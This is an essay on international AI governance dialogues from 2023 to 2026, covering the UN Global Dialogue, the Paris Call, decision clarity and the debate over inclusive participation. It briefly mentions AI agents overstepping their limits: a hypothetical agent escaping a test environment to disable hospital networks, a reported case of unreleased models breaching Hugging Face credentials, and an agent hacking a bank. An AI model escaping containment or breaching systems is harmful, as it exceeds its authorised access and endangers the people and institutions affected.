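# From Global AI Dialogues to Practical Cooperation on AI Safety: Wide Participation and Clear Decisions

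## What international AI dialogues are and what they can decide

International AI dialogues are recurring meetings at which governments, and often companies, scientists and civil society groups, discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Many of these meetings, though not all, lack the power to adopt a text. Their number has grown quickly since 2023, but few end in a decision that a named party must carry out.

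Two meetings held in 2026 show the range of international AI dialogues. On 6 and 7 July the United Nations convened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*; *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) puts attendance above 4,200. Two months later the diplomats who chaired it released an 18-page summary. Its four main findings, listed in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are points of "emerging convergence", for example that no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of the four specifies who must act or sets a date.

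On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to discuss the most capable AI systems. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration on evaluating models, on the duties of the companies that build them and on warning others of serious incidents. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories. The text stayed open for endorsement, and a day later *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Most of the UN's 193 member states had no part in the text, although the signatories describe the risks as "inherently global".

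### Who takes part, and what comes out

A multilateral process takes place between governments, and only governments decide. A multistakeholder process is also open to companies, researchers, engineers and civil society, who may help write the text in one process but only be allowed to make a statement in another. An outsider can therefore learn from the label who may take part, but very little about who may decide. The UN Dialogue combines the two. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created it, "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" take part in the discussion, and governments later hold consultations among themselves to agree on "common understandings".

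Consensus means that a text passes if no participating government formally objects, even if some dislike it. The UN General Assembly's record of that resolution, dated 26 August 2025, reads "Adopted without vote". At the same meeting, according to a UN press account, the Assembly passed an unrelated text by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions and the United States opposed. Any government can block consensus by objecting, but if the body is allowed to vote, the objector may be outvoted. Where consensus is the only permitted way to decide, one objector can stop the text.

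Meetings also differ in the documents they produce. A co-chairs' summary is an account of a meeting that its leaders issue in their own name. Because participants do not have to approve the wording, the co-chairs can report disagreement freely, but nobody can hold a government to what the summary contains. Very large meetings often end with such a summary. In July 2025, more than ten thousand people from around 170 countries joined a dialogue in Geneva under the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications. The dialogue's outcome was the co-chairs' summary, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025).

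A negotiated outcome, by contrast, is a text whose wording governments have agreed, whether or not it is legally binding. The drafting of the 2025 resolution shows that governments care about the difference. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) traces the changes. The June draft provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. The draft that the United Nations (2025) published on 17 July replaced it with negotiations on a declaration. The final version provides only for consultations, and their product is "common understandings" rather than a declaration.

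Diplomats also sort talks by the participants' official standing. Official talks (Track 1) are between governments, semi-official talks (Track 1.5) mix officials with private experts, and unofficial talks (Track 2) involve only private experts. American and Chinese participants have met in all three ways. UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a semi-official meeting in New York on 5 February 2026, where ambassadors, UN officials, industry representatives and civil society spent two hours discussing the year's AI diplomacy. Such a meeting cannot commit a government, but it lets people try out an idea before a minister has to defend it in public. Organisers often add the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) follows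 this rule in its account of a July 2026 discussion.

### The five parts of a clear decision

A process has decision clarity when its participants know in advance what the question is, who will decide it, by what rule and date, and who must then act on the decision.

Suppose thirty governments want to warn one another when an AI system causes serious harm across a border, for instance when an AI agent escapes a developer's test environment and disables hospital networks in three countries. A conference text might call on all parties to "strengthen timely information sharing". Every delegation could sign that, but nobody would know whom to call during an incident. The organisers would have to settle five things.

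| Part | Left open | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should states share more information about AI incidents? | Should each government require developers on its territory to report a defined class of incident within 24 hours, and pass the report on within another 24? |
| Decider | "The international community" | Ministers of the thirty governments; companies and researchers comment on the draft but have no vote |
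| Rule | None stated | Two thirds in favour, binding only the governments that vote yes |
| Date | "In due course" | Comments close on 31 March, ministers vote on 15 June, and without two thirds the proposal lapses |
| Who acts | "All stakeholders" | Each government that voted yes names a duty officer by 1 September; a named secretariat runs a trial alert by 1 December and publishes who answered |

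Each gap causes a different problem. If the question is vague, two governments can vote yes to different things, one thinking of cyberattacks and the other of chatbots that harm children. If nobody has said who decides, a company may mistake an invitation to comment for a right to approve. Without a rule, nobody knows whether a single objection blocks the decision, and the chair has to improvise. Without a date, a reluctant party can prevent a decision by waiting. The final part is perhaps the easiest to leave out, because a declaration looks complete without it.

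Signatories of the Paris Call, which deals with the same subject, see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". The text doesn't specify who will decide this, by what rule or by when, or who is responsible, so a small meeting does not necessarily produce clear decisions. The text is firmer on shutdown mechanisms, which developers commit to install for models within their control. This establishes who must act and what they must do, but not by when.

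How clear a decision is does not depend on its legal force. A voluntary scheme can have all five parts, and a treaty can be vague about most of them. A clear decision can also be unfair, for example when a handful of governments decide a matter that affects a hundred others.

### Forms of cooperation, from weak to strong

Practical cooperation is joint work that changes what states or developers do, as distinct from shared statements. The forms below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding for participants, and the weakest are better seen as groundwork.

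To share a vocabulary, participants need only use the same words for the same things. "Frontier AI", for example, means general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (Oweke, 2026), a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries credits the 2023 Bletchley Declaration with creating an international vocabulary for frontier risks. Computer Weekly lists 28 governments and the European Union as having agreed to the declaration. Common terms do not change anyone's conduct by themselves, but without them, test results and incident reports from different countries are hard to compare.

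Shared evidence requires governments to let scientists they do not control describe the risks. The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, serve in a personal capacity, disclose conflicts of interest and write a yearly report. The UN General Assembly wants the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so governments keep full control over how they respond to its findings.

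Joint tests need access to models, computing power, trained staff and governments willing to show each other their methods. Technical bodies from nine countries and the European Commission founded a network for this work in San Francisco in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). Access to models is the hard part because it often depends on the developer's consent, and testers with no right of access can examine only what a company chooses to show them. Tanner and colleagues explain that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with five developers, and that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework in which companies may give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

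Incident alerts require participants to disclose bad news quickly, when disclosure is least convenient. Participants need a common definition of an incident, a contact who answers at any hour and some protection for confidential details. The sender also has to trust that recipients will not exploit the weakness it has revealed. Even jurisdictions within one country have to coordinate on how to define an AI incident, as New York and California have done. A speaker at the July discussion pointed to an incident that had already involved more than one company, in which OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

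Company commitments involve the people who make many of the relevant choices. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that a small number of private firms decide what frontier AI to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A firm that makes a commitment accepts a burden that its rivals may refuse, and usually no outside body can enforce the promise. The newest example is the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development whose signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December 2026). Such promises have no fixed place in the order because some are much more demanding than others. A general principle requires less of a company than a working alert system does, while a promise to stop training at a stated level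 of danger would require far more.

Binding limits with verification require the most from governments. They would have to agree on a line that no developer may cross, write it into law, let others check compliance, perhaps by inspecting data centres or the records of training runs, and accept consequences for a breach. Chesterman regards the lack of such red lines, above all for AI that humans could not control or contain, as the main gap in global AI governance. A treaty does not necessarily set red lines. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, of 5 September 2024, has legal force, but it sets general obligations on human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit what developers may build.

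### The main forums from 2023 to 2026

Governments have held AI summits, with companies attending, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul on 21 May 2024 (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024), in Paris on 11 February 2025 (The Brussels Times, *Paris Summit*, 2025) and in New Delhi in February 2026. At the UN, an expert advisory body on AI reported in 2023 and 2024, and member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a negotiated text, on 22 September 2024. The network of safety institutes, a technical body, began on 21 November 2024. The telecommunication union's AI Governance Dialogue, a multistakeholder meeting, followed on 10 July 2025, and Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition led by the United States, in December 2025. For the summer of 2026, Tanner and colleagues list the G7 leaders' summit in Évian (15–17 June), the UN Global Dialogue (6–7 July), the multistakeholder AI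 for Good summit in Geneva (7–10 July) and the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with its intergovernmental meeting (17–20 July). In Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. On 21 September, leaders of more than twenty countries issued a joint appeal, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*). The UN Security Council, an intergovernmental body, met on AI two days later. The Paris Call, a declaration by governments and companies, followed on 9 November, and the Dumfries House Principles, a set of company commitments, in early December.

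### Four positions

The disagreement over how to organise these forums reflects a tension between breadth, meaning how many parties an agreement includes, and depth, meaning how far it makes them depart from what they would have done anyway. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the inclusiveness that gives the UN process legitimacy also makes agreement on substance harder. But narrow membership leaves many states out. The UN estimated in 2024 that the seven wealthy G7 states had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. Chesterman adds that human rights norms began with wide participation and shallow obligations, so a shallow agreement can deepen over time.

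There are four competing positions on how to proceed. The first is that every country must take part. Oweke argues that the UN is the only platform where all countries can shape rules that others will otherwise write for them. The second is that participants need influence over the outcome as well as a hearing. Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* reflects this concern and includes a request that the co-chairs' summary recognise points from civil society. The third is that small groups of capable states and companies should move first, because the United States and China alone hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. The fourth is that forums should divide the work according to what each does well, with the UN coordinating them, a role one speaker at the July discussion compared to conducting an orchestra.

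## The case for including every country

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a "globally inclusive" framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, "within the next year". He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight*, Dominican Republic Post, 2026, reprinted from Al Jazeera).

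Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also advocates universal participation. He used to negotiate on AI at the UN for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and now writes in a personal capacity. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) propose a system centred on the UN. They led the work for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and most contributors come from Chinese universities, companies and agencies.

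Their combined argument has four premises:

- AI harms cross borders.
- States that had no part in writing rules resist or ignore them.
- A gap in any one country's rules gives a developer or an attacker somewhere to operate.
- Only a universal body can speak for everyone affected.

The argument makes two claims, that people affected by AI should in fairness have a say in governing it, and that rules work better when every state takes part. The fairness claim could hold even if universal talks produced weaker rules. The claim about effectiveness is harder to establish, but someone who cares only about preventing disasters would need to be convinced of it.

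### Harms that cross borders

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacks a bank in her country, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). She added that small states often get no say on "the rules that affect them". In her example, Barbados would bear the loss despite having had no influence over how the company built or tested the agent. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres argued more generally in Bridgetown that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it.

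It is harder to say how common such harm is. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322, or about 3%, affected more than one member state. These figures cover cyberattacks whether or not they involved AI, and the 3% excludes attacks from abroad that hit only one country. The paper also reports that documented AI incidents rose from roughly 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024, but this measures only volume, and better reporting may explain part of the rise.

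The exact share of harms that come from abroad matters little to the fairness claim, since a country that suffers even one serious harm from abroad has grounds to be heard. The premise gives weaker support to the effectiveness claim, because it shows that a government cannot protect its people alone, but not that it needs every other country's help. If the dangerous agent comes from a laboratory in California, Barbados needs the United States to act, but it is not obvious that Barbados also needs Laos to act.

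A better argument about effectiveness is that broad participation could bring in knowledge that improves AI testing. The day before the summit, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. allAfrica reports that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, "from African languages to Caribbean creoles". Testers in London or San Francisco would probably miss some of these failures. But a testing network could gain knowledge of local languages by recruiting local partners, without giving every government a part in making the rules.

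### The tax precedent

Oweke uses international tax to show that states resist rules they did not shape. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, produced a "two-pillar solution" that deals partly with which governments may tax which share of a multinational company's profits. Many developing countries considered the allocation unfair, so they sought a Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation at the UN, where every country has a seat. Oweke sees the same logic in sovereign debt, where developing countries that borrow now have their own platform to counter a system largely driven by creditors.

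Oweke's lesson is to prevent unfair structures from forming. Governments that have found one painful to correct would rather start at the UN than depend on technology and rules they did not help develop.

The tax case partly supports this, since it shows that dissatisfied states will look for another forum. A small group that finishes its rules quickly may therefore see the argument reopen elsewhere. But the complaint Oweke describes is about the content of the rules, and a government that loses revenue under a rule may object to it however large its role in the negotiation. Oweke doesn't say whether the dissatisfied countries broke or ignored the OECD rules. Governments are still pursuing the UN convention, so it isn't evidence that countries comply better with rules made at the UN.

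AI also differs from tax in what developing countries can withhold. A government that dislikes a tax rule can often tax the companies on its territory in its own way. Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate, but they do have customers. Mottley wants governments to have a "kill switch", the ability to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and says that it "has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados would struggle to obtain that condition alone, but a hundred countries insisting on it together would have a better chance. This is perhaps the most practical reason for small states to organise.

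### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Like the UN tax convention, it might be a response by countries that others had left out. It might also be a product of the rivalry between China and the United States.

The membership gives some support to the first reading. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. None of the 29 belongs to the G7, whose members were the only countries that had joined all the main AI initiatives by 2024. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also names Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos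 and Kazakhstan. It reports that the organisation will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter and that Guterres attended the signing. Oweke had named Delhi, Brasília and Jakarta as places where new actors were competing for influence over AI rules, and two of those governments, Brazil's and Indonesia's, signed the agreement.

Exclusion explains the timing less well. Every signatory that belongs to the UN already had a seat in its Global Dialogue, which had closed nine days earlier. In the tax dispute, developing countries moved from a narrow forum to a universal one, but in Shanghai they joined a narrower one. China, the founder, was hardly an outsider either. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration and has the world's second-largest share of AI computing power. Tanner and colleagues trace the proposal to Premier Li Qiang in 2025 and describe China's ambition as an alternative institutional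 structure for AI governance. China does face another kind of exclusion, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh object to export controls and "technological blockades", which a seat at the UN would not remove.

Kazakhstan complicates both readings. Tanner and colleagues list it among the ten partners that joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, in June 2026. Three weeks later, it joined China's organisation at the signing in Shanghai. Joining both is inconsistent with protesting against American-led clubs or choosing a side. Rivalry seems to better explain why China founded the organisation, while smaller members may simply want access to technology and a place in whatever forum offers it. The terms on which China provides computing power or training would reveal more about these members' motives than the list of signatories does.

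### Gaps in the rules

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn of a "barrel effect", in which a regulatory gap in any single country could grow into a global risk, just as a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows. Chesterman describes one way this could happen: companies look for permissive jurisdictions, and strict rules may drive research away. He gives the example of American stem-cell research, which fell behind after a moratorium in 2001. In September 2026, Guterres similarly warned that voluntary pauses in AI development would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

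How much a gap matters depends on the activity. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, which few countries have, so a country without large data centres offers a developer little refuge at present. An attacker using an existing model needs far less computing power and can work from almost anywhere. The premise is therefore strong for misuse and weaker for training, though it would be stronger for training if training became cheaper or data centres spread.

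Signing an agreement does not close a gap if the government lacks the staff to enforce it. Advocates of universal participation recognise this. Guterres's proposed framework includes support so that every country can apply it, and he has also proposed a global fund for building AI capacity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants in Bridgetown suggested shared regional pools of the processors that run AI models. Such help strengthens the case for universal participation but also makes participation more expensive to support. Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed global AI institutions at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

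If a single gap can undo everyone's protection, as advocates of including every country argue, then a universal agreement depends on its least willing member. Under consensus, that member has a veto. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that consensus is also harder to reach because technologically advanced countries concentrate on breakthroughs, competitive advantage and security, while developing countries put access and capacity first. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

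The best reply is that these differences make a bargain possible. Poorer countries could accept safety duties in return for training and computing power, but they can hardly negotiate this if they are absent. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections with technical assistance. But a narrower coalition can also reach companies outside its members' territory. French President Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. This would give any developer that wanted to sell to the coalition a reason to comply, wherever it was based, but it would give no such reason to an attacker with nothing to sell.

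### Who can speak for everyone

Guterres maintains that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world. He said in Geneva that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures", as reported in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. On fairness, this is the strongest part of the case. It does not require the UN to do all the work, since Guterres said at the Dialogue's launch that it would complement efforts at the OECD, the G7 and regional organisations, according to the United Nations.

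Some of the supporting claims need qualification. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The General Assembly, where every member has a seat, had already adopted resolutions on AI, so his statement is hard to accept literally, though he may have meant specialised international meetings. He also told the Geneva audience that 193 nations were entering the process together, but CADE counted delegations from 163. A small government may have a seat but lack the people to fill it. Attendance also gives citizens no say if their government ignores them.

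Legitimacy doesn't guarantee that powerful states will comply. Chesterman notes that those who hold power over AI "may have little incentive" to use it towards a common end. He calls the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. He contrasts it with climate change, where action remains difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. Nearly every country joined the main agreements on both problems, so broad membership alone cannot explain why one effort succeeded and the other struggled.

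More than eighty countries are advancing AI strategies or laws based on different philosophies. Oweke replies that without a universal forum to coordinate them, states would compete to spread their own models of regulation, while AI systems that operate across borders would escape clear accountability. Guterres likewise argued in Geneva that a patchwork of incompatible rules "protects no one". That is probably too strong, since a strict national law can still protect the people it covers. But incompatible tests and definitions would make it harder for governments to use one another's evidence.

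### A framework within a year

Guterres's call settles some parts of a clear decision: the subject, the deadline (November 2027) and who decides (the UN's member states). According to allAfrica, the proposed contents include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council the day after the summit that governments should use the Dialogue and the scientific panel to build this cooperation.

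He did not propose a voting rule or name anyone to produce a draft. His goal is also unclear. He asked governments in one statement to develop the framework within a year, and in another to "begin discussions" on it, which they could do without agreeing on anything. He leaves office at the end of December, and governments had not chosen a successor when he spoke.

The UN's schedule may run past the deadline. Oweke expects the review of the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028. Member states could use it to launch negotiations on an international legal instrument, or to shut down the UN's work on AI. They could agree on a voluntary framework sooner, but according to the Al Jazeera article, international regulation is a distant prospect while the United States and China compete for the lead.

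### Evidence that would settle the effectiveness claim

Neither Guterres's Geneva speech nor Oweke's essay cites a survey experiment or comparative study on whether states are more likely to accept or obey a rule made through an inclusive procedure. Researchers could test this by showing officials in countries outside the G7 the same draft duty to report serious AI incidents, telling a random half that the G7 wrote it and the other half that all UN members did. Within each half, some officials would see a version that pays for a reporting office. If support depended on the supposed author even when the funding was the same, procedure would matter in its own right. If support depended only on the funding, the tax dispute would look more like an argument about content.

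Support in a survey is not the same as compliance. A study could compare how well states follow agreements they helped negotiate with how well they follow agreements they joined later. States that choose to negotiate may already be more willing to comply, so the most useful cases would be those in which something unrelated to willingness, such as a cap on seats, kept some states out of the negotiations.

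To test the claim about gaps, investigators would have to trace serious AI incidents to the countries where the developers or attackers operated. If most came from countries already inside a narrow agreement, adding distant members would prevent few of them, but the case for including every country would be much stronger if developers or attackers repeatedly moved to countries outside it.

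## The case for giving participants influence, not only a hearing

Many civil society groups and academics argue that the organisers of AI forums invite a range of participants but reserve decisions for governments and companies. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "participation paradox" because civil society gets more invitations to speak at AI summits but still has little role in setting agendas or making decisions.

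These critics also give reasons other than fairness. Davies, in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, warns that AI governance will lack legitimacy, and may provoke a public backlash, unless affected people help shape it. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, add that the people closest to AI systems in use have evidence that a central UN meeting might miss.

### Arnstein's ladder of participation

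The critics' main standard for judging participation comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined citizen participation as citizen power and ranked eight kinds of it by how much control citizens had over the result. On the two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, officials used committees to win people's support or correct their attitudes. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism because officials did not have to act on what they heard. Citizens held real power only on the top three rungs, which were partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

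Her examples came from federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. At a meeting in New Haven, officials asked 300 residents for a show of hands on each part of a plan they had not helped to write, and called this "participation in planning". Philadelphia's officials also wrote an application of more than 400 pages without consulting residents, but a community spokesman threatened a protest unless residents had time to review it. Residents then rewrote the section on their own role, and the city submitted their version word for word. Their organisation gained five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month, and the power to hold up plans until both sides had settled their differences. The city council kept a final veto.

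The ladder measures power, which is not quite the same as influence. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. Residents explained that the shops also gave credit and cashed cheques, and the planners agreed to set up credit institutions instead. The residents changed the plan even though they were only consulted. But unlike residents in Philadelphia, they could not insist, so they relied on the planners' willingness to listen.

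### AI processes on the ladder

Most organisers of participatory AI projects stop at consultation. *Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 such projects, the vast majority of which asked particular communities about narrow details of implementation. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022) distinguishes consultation, in which people comment on subjects that others have chosen, from partnership, in which they help choose the subjects.

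| Rung | What participants can do | AI process at roughly this level |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Learn what others have decided or plan to do | Public entry to the New Delhi summit in 2026 |
| Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance of any effect | Written submissions to the first UN Global Dialogue |
| Placation | Advise from an official seat while others decide | The Paris summit's steering committee and working groups |
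| Partnership | Negotiate terms that neither side can change alone | No clear case for civil society at the summits |
| Delegated power | Hold a majority or a veto | Community councils planned in Malawi to oversee a crisis-reporting system's data, updates and deployment |

The Malawi councils are an early experiment, and it is much easier to give residents authority over one local system than over an international negotiation.

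A single meeting can also put different participants on different rungs. In *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, Apar Gupta (2026) argues that the New Delhi format gave multinational companies parity with governments and let them negotiate possible rules directly. If so, companies had something close to partnership at a summit where most charities could only speak.

### Agendas, drafts and costs at the summits

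Shortly before the New Delhi summit, Apar Gupta analysed the 793 public events on its programme. Government bodies helped organise about 40%, and companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. That left roughly 200 events for everyone else, which is a lot of speaking time. Gupta's stronger complaint is about access to leaders, because chief executives had their own round table but labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing comparable. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak et al., 2026) describes a similar pattern at earlier summits, where hosts reserved the second day for closed talks between governments and industry that included very few civil society participants.

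According to Hickok and colleagues, civil society could not attend on the day India's prime minister spoke to heads of state and senior executives. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report the same complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, who made it on a panel held in a distant room during the last session of the last day.

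Amnesty International's *Global/India* (2026) goes further, describing strong civil society engagement on rights as "woefully absent from the start". That is hard to reconcile with the working groups and accredited civil society events that Hickok and colleagues list, or with their own side event, which drew more than 400 experts. Amnesty's description is more accurate about civil society's influence than about its attendance. Most of these critics wanted a larger role for groups like their own, so their accounts of being excluded are more reliable than their judgements of how much access would have been enough.

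Governments also saw draft declarations before the public did. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a restricted note, gave EU governments the Paris text three days before the summit. An earlier version became public only through a leak, in Transformer's *Leaked*. TEDIC, a digital rights group whose director attended the summit, reports criticism in *AI Action Summit* that the drafters had not consulted civil society or academics beforehand. Yet the final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, was issued in the name of participants who included "representatives of civil society".

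On 10 February 2026, six days before the New Delhi summit opened, EU governments received a revised text of its declaration in another restricted document, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). TIME reported during the summit week that few details were public. Neither EU document rules out that a host shared a draft privately with outsiders, but a group without such contacts could hardly propose changes to wording it had never seen.

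Cost narrowed participation further. Delhi hotel rooms reached $6,000 a night, according to Apar Gupta. Four dozen academic and civil society experts relied on travel support from a project run partly by the Global Network Initiative. Before the Paris summit, Amnesty International (2025) criticised the organisers for failing to support human rights advocates who needed visas. The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Cost may remain a barrier there, because Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities.

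### The charge of participation-washing

Van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*, accuses companies, charities and governments of "participation-washing", in which "inclusion is simulated and dissent is metabolized into polite irrelevance". Van Geuns argues that they collect criticism, turn it into harmless reports and present the exercise as proof of oversight while keeping full control. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, quotes a related warning that participation could "mask uneven power relations" and so prolong an extractive relationship.

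To prove this charge, a critic has to show both that the consultation was weak and that the organisers used people's presence to claim legitimacy. The Paris summit comes fairly close to meeting that test, since its draft statement praised an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" although, by TEDIC's account, the drafters had consulted neither civil society nor academia. But Hickok and colleagues call the impact of the Paris steering committee and working groups "variable", which suggests that some of this work had an effect. Van Geuns also argues that the system works this way by design, but proving that would take stronger evidence, such as the organisers' internal plans.

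Civil society groups have reason to consider staying away from the summits if attending lends legitimacy to a process that ignores them. Deshmukh and colleagues ask whether these groups should engage with the summits at all, given that campaigns against AI companies are strongest at national and local level. They see some reason to continue, because even an unfavourable summit can start a useful argument. For example, the British summit's focus on future dangers provoked a debate about present harms.

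Arnstein's evidence suggests that hosts will rarely share power unprompted. Only about 15 of the first 75 cities in the federal Model Cities programme shared it to a significant degree, and angry residents had forced all but one of those to do so. The residents could threaten to oppose a federal grant that the city wanted. Civil society has no equivalent leverage at an AI summit, because it can only refuse to attend, and the host can issue a declaration without its approval.

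### Routes, hubs, obligations and a citizens' track

Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, accept that the UN Dialogue's consultations brought in many civil society voices. But they want formal routes for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities, findings and recommendations, with as much legitimacy as evidence from scientists and governments. They also propose regional hubs that would meet repeatedly and have the mandate and money to influence the agenda over time. Participants in a one-off regional consultation cannot do this, because they have no later meeting at which to ask what happened to their advice.

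Aneja and Gupta's most demanding proposal concerns harms that researchers and communities have already documented extensively. The Dialogue would separate these harms from questions that need more debate, and use them to set expectations for frontier companies and governments, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. This answers the worry that participation only prolongs discussion. But Aneja and Gupta acknowledge that the UN cannot turn dialogue into enforceable commitments by itself, so they want the Dialogue to give regulators and civil society tools they can use in their own countries, such as procurement standards and incident-reporting mechanisms. They do not specify who would decide whether the evidence of a harm is sufficient, and companies would probably contest that decision hardest.

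A citizens' track would bring in members of the public as well as organised groups. Davies's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* proposes "docking points" where the results of public deliberation would enter the official process, for example before organisers fix the agenda or in a slot on the main programme. Local assemblies around the world would discuss the Dialogue's questions, and a transnational assembly might later do the same. One model is the Global Citizens' Assembly linked to the 2025 UN climate conference, which brought together 100 people chosen by lot (sortition). They spent more than 40 hours learning about the subject before making recommendations.

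According to *Citizens' Track on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026), supporters of the track met at the UN's Geneva headquarters in July 2026 to plan practical steps. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* lists the Swiss foreign ministry among the project's first funders. Swiss support may help because Switzerland hosts the next summit and can create ways for the project to connect with it.

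DemocracyNext objects that a global citizens' assembly would have no public authority "with teeth" to give its advice to, and recommends local, regional and EU assemblies instead. This is a strong objection, because an assembly that reports to the Dialogue would rank no higher than placation on Arnstein's ladder, and no government would have to act even if the assembly fully succeeded in changing a co-chairs' summary. Davies can reply that local assemblies linked to the Dialogue would also put pressure on national governments, which do have such authority.

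### Representation, company influence and delay

Civil society groups choose themselves, and the people they speak for usually cannot vote them out. Arnstein reported the same weakness in Model Cities, where most city agencies worked with groups that did not genuinely represent their neighbourhoods. How much this matters depends on the group's role. A charity that documents wrongful benefit cuts by an algorithm needs sound evidence, which others can check, rather than an electorate. A body with a vote or a veto needs a better claim to speak for others. Choosing its members by lot can partly support that claim, although organisers still choose the questions and the experts.

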